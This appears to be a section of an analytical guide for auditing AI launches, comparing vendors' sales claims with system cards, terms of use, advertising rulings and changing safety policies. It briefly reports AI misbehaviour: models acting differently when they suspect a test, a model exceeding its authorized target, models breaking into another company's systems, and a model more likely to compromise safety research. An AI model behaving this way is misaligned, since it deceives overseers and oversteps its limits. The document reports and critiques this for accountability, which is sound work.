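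The customer page also gives no figure for how often the safeguards work. paddo reports that in Anthropic's own tests of the previous version, every successful attack ran on the fallback model, the weaker model that takes over when a question is flagged. Buyers should therefore read the fallback model's system card too.

Anthropic recommends Opus 5.5 for most work, so its system card is also worth reading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test. It also reports that, when working as an agent without its production safeguards, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Customers normally get the model with those safeguards, so the refusal result doesn't measure what customers will see, but it is a reason to ask how well the safeguards work.

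**Supervision.** Anthropic's customer page describes Fable running engineering work for days and coordinating more than a thousand subagents, copies of a model that work on parts of a task. It doesn't suggest how often a person should check on them. Anthropic measures its models' behavior in simulated situations and has an AI investigator examine what is happening inside the model. A judge then scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more for "evaluation awareness" means the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this affected its behavior in some way.

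Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the system card gives almost no estimate of how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour. If the model behaves better when it suspects a test, the results will make it look safer than it is. This weakens the evidence that Fable "keeps itself honest", though it doesn't show that the model is dishonest on long tasks. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the figure, since a developer could avoid reporting one by not looking for test awareness.

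The six results can't be used to rank the two companies. Anthropic's sales text is a whole page and OpenAI's is only an opening, so Anthropic had more chances to contradict itself. A second coder should also classify the pairs before anyone relies on the results.

### "Delegate tasks with greater confidence"

OpenAI had made a much clearer claim about supervision two months earlier, in September. In *GPT-6 Astra*, it introduced "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" and told customers they could "delegate tasks with greater confidence in Astra's judgment". As evidence, OpenAI described a new test of what a model does when a task is difficult or impossible. In that test, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

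OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. Six days later, it added a warning that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings" and told readers to consider the test result alongside the model's remaining failures, its awareness of being tested and the limits of monitoring. The announcement and the warning differ in scope, because OpenAI used one kind of test to support a claim about delegating tasks in general.

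The 0% figure also needs more detail, starting with the number of trials, which determines how much it proves (by the rule of three). OpenAI measured the older model's 48% "without production safeguards", but the sentence doesn't make clear whether the 0% was measured the same way. OpenAI had based the test on the Hugging Face incident, in which models it was testing broke into another company's systems. If it had also trained GPT-6 Astra on similar situations, a good score would be less surprising. The September revision explained which tests OpenAI had built after training, which readers need to know to judge the score.

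In September, OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios" than its predecessor, but a customer can't assume that this claim applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which has its own system card from November. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was less resistant to jailbreaks before OpenAI adjusted its refusals, and Mowshowitz thought the adjustment only partly fixed the problem.

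### Reassuring summaries

A developer can also disclose a problem fully in its system card and leave it out of the summary. In its June announcement of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic said Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour was "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". It inferred that Fable 5's level would be similar, since the two are the same model.

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at the Norwegian research institute Simula, cites tests by the British government's AI institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. The new model and its safeguards were also worse at blocking prompt injection, and the handling of self-harm risks had declined. The researchers concluded that Anthropic had reported these results "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". They found comparable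 declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

"Seven times" could mean an increase from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. Anthropic's "low" described an overall average, which can stay the same while one behaviour gets much worse. The two statements are compatible, but a customer who plans to use the model for safety research needs to know about the sevenfold increase.

Some system cards don't explain how test results support the developer's conclusion about a model's safety. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, published *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. It found that leading developers seldom explained why their test results implied that their models lacked dangerous capabilities. A developer might report that a model matched experts on several biology tests and then conclude that it was below the danger threshold, without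 stating what score would have crossed it. The finding concerns the companies' reasoning and doesn't show that any of the models was dangerous.

Mowshowitz made the same complaint about Mythos 5.2. Anthropic decided that the model's improved biology results did not cross its next threshold. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know "what kind of higher number would have triggered the threshold".

Anthropic has been more specific about AI that speeds up AI research. In the Opus 5.5 card, it said its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of its pace of development. Shortly before the launch of Mythos 5.2, the testing organization METR estimated that AI was accelerating research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed. Outsiders could see how close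 the decision was because Anthropic had given a numerical threshold.

### System cards that came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. A Google executive told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental", that the company had already tested the model for safety, and that a card would follow once the model was generally available. Google published a short card in mid-April. Calling the release "experimental" delayed the card, even though customers could already use the model and Google was advertising its scores.

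That August, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking a promise, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, to be open about its safety testing. Google said it was meeting its commitments. The dispute was partly about what counts as a release, so an investigator should record the first day that ordinary customers could use a model, whatever the developer called that release.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, also without a card. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI published no results at the time. Safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the release publicly. Both work for xAI's competitors, but anyone could confirm that the card was missing. xAI published one in late August.

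A card published six weeks after launch still has some value to researchers, but it can't inform the decision of a business that signed a contract in the first week. An audit should therefore record the card's publication date in its own column and, for the weeks before that date, label each sales claim "no safety claim available".

### Terms that disclaim what the launch promises

Microsoft told customers in Copilot's terms of use that the assistant was "for entertainment purposes only" and that they should not rely on it for important advice. People began sharing this warning online in 2026, while Microsoft was selling Copilot as a tool for work. Microsoft told PCMag that the phrase was left over from an earlier version of the product and that the company would change it.

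The mismatch was smaller than it looked, because those terms were for the consumer assistant, and businesses that buy Microsoft 365 Copilot sign different ones. But Microsoft called both products Copilot, so a customer could easily have assumed that the disclaimer applied to the office version, or that the office version's advertising applied to the free one.

OpenAI has for some time told individual users in its terms not to treat the output as a "sole source of truth" or a substitute for professional advice. Its headline for GPT-6.2 is "A new standard for professional work". These statements are compatible, because an accountant can use the model to prepare a tax return and then check it. They would conflict if OpenAI told the accountant that checking was unnecessary.

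Anthropic's consumer terms have told users to confirm outputs independently before relying on them, but its page for Fable 5.2 says the model "questions and verifies its own work". A customer might reasonably think that a model that checks itself needs less checking by a person. Anthropic could reply that self-checking reduces errors without eliminating them, as it does for people. Adding a sentence to the page about which results still need a human check would resolve the mismatch.

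Nearly every software company disclaims accuracy, so a general disclaimer is weak evidence that a company doubts its product. Specific disclaimers are more informative. If the terms forbid using a model's output to decide who gets a loan, but a salesperson offers the product for that purpose, the sales pitch contradicts the terms.

### Advertising self-regulation

The National Advertising Division (NAD), the US self-regulatory body, reviews advertisements and recommends changes. Companies can refuse, but the NAD may then refer the case to the FTC. It has reviewed AI claims by four large technology companies:

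| Company | What it advertised | What the NAD questioned | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | Apple Intelligence, including a more capable Siri, was "available now" | Several features arrived after the iPhone 16 went on sale, and the new Siri had not arrived at all | Changed the wording and stopped running a Siri advertisement |
| Google | A video in which Gemini seemed to respond instantly to speech and drawings | Whether the video showed how the product really performed | Withdrew the video during the review |
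| Microsoft | Copilot worked across all of a customer's data, and up to 75% of users said it made them more productive | Some functions needed extra manual steps, and the study measured only how productive people felt | Agreed to follow the recommendations |
| Samsung | A refrigerator that recognized the food inside it | The camera could identify only a limited list of foods | Dropped the claim |

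Apple and Microsoft said they disagreed with parts of the findings. Apple objected to the findings about features that customers could already use by the time of the decision in April 2025. Its footnotes said that some features would come later, but the NAD thought the footnotes were not prominent enough to correct the impression given by "available now". The FTC judges disclosures the same way under its net impression test.

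Google disclosed under its 2023 video that it had shortened the sequences, but the disclosure did not mention that the spoken conversation viewers seemed to be watching had never taken place. Google later confirmed that it had made the video using still images and typed prompts.

Microsoft's case, decided in June 2025, is the most useful for people who audit AI launches, because productivity is one of the most common sales claims. The NAD accepted that users had felt more productive, but to support a claim that their productivity had actually increased, Microsoft would have had to measure their work, for example by timing the same tasks with and without Copilot.

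The NAD compared these advertisements with the products and the companies' evidence, and did not use system cards in its published findings. It often acts on complaints from competitors, who know the products well and have a commercial reason to look for exaggeration. Competitors have less reason to complain when everyone in the industry makes the same claim.

### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, two weeks before it launched Fable 5.2. It has therefore described the dangers of its technology to investors, researchers and customers within about two months of one another:

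| Where | What Anthropic or its chief executive said | What the statement covers |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus, October 2026 | Human extinction is among the risks | AI in general, with no date |
| System card for Opus 5.5, September 2026 | The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is "low" | The company's current models |
| Customer page for Fable 5.2, November 2026 | The model's abilities could help people "build dangerous bioweapons" without safeguards | Deliberate misuse of one model |
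| Dario Amodei, September 2025 | A 25% chance that things go "really, really badly" | The whole future of AI |

The statements containing "extinction" and "low" differ in scope, so they don't show that the company tells investors one thing and researchers another, as a critic could claim. Someone can think that today's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe and that much stronger ones might. The customer page is also franker than most sales material, since few companies mention bioweapons to potential subscribers.

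Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 raised the company's rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". A reader who saw only the November launch would not know that Anthropic had become more worried during the year.

Lawyers have good reason to overstate risks in a prospectus, so it is not surprising when one describes risks more gravely than a product page does. It would be more revealing if a prospectus described a danger more mildly than the company's safety documents do, and Mowshowitz believed Anthropic's filing did this.

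That criticism also has an innocent explanation. Risk factors have to concern harm to the investment, so a lawyer drafting them will write more about lawsuits and lost customers than about human extinction. To test the criticism, an investigator could take each danger that Anthropic rates in its system cards, find the matching passage in the prospectus, and record whether the filing gives the same rating, a milder one or none. A missing rating would be the easiest to defend, since the prospectus can refer readers to other documents.

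Anthropic presents safety to business customers as a reason to buy, and investors would want to know whether its safeguards reduce sales. Evidence that they do includes the 5.1 points that Fable 5.1 lost on Terminal-Bench and the business that Anthropic says it lost by keeping its limits on military use.

### Promises that change

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, grades the leading developers in its AI Safety Index. The July 2026 edition highlighted companies that had weakened earlier commitments. The institute wants stricter regulation and chooses its own criteria, but the changes are easy to check by comparing dated copies of the policies.

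In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safety measures could handle. In February 2026 it replaced this with a more flexible policy. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone while competitors continued. That is a serious argument, and Anthropic announced the change openly, but a customer who had chosen the company because of the 2023 promise might not have heard about the change.

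OpenAI rewrote its safety framework in April 2025. It stopped tracking persuasion, the risk category that had given GPT-4o its "medium" rating the year before. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI said it would do this only after confirming that the risk had changed, and would announce it publicly.

These revisions make it easy to accuse a company of breaking a promise that was no longer in force. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. In November 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra after determining that it met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, according to the system card quoted by Mowshowitz. OpenAI had replaced the 2023 rule by then. The two ratings also aren't directly comparable, because the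 2023 rating described the risk that remained after safeguards, while the 2026 rating describes what the model can do before them.

Checking a launch only against the current policy causes the opposite error, because a company that deletes a promise the day before a launch will look consistent. The investigator should record the dates of each promise, every later change and the launch, then judge the model by the policy in force when customers first got it. The deleted promise goes in a separate list with the company's reason for dropping it. If the sales team still uses the old promise in its slides, that promise also belongs in the list of mismatches.
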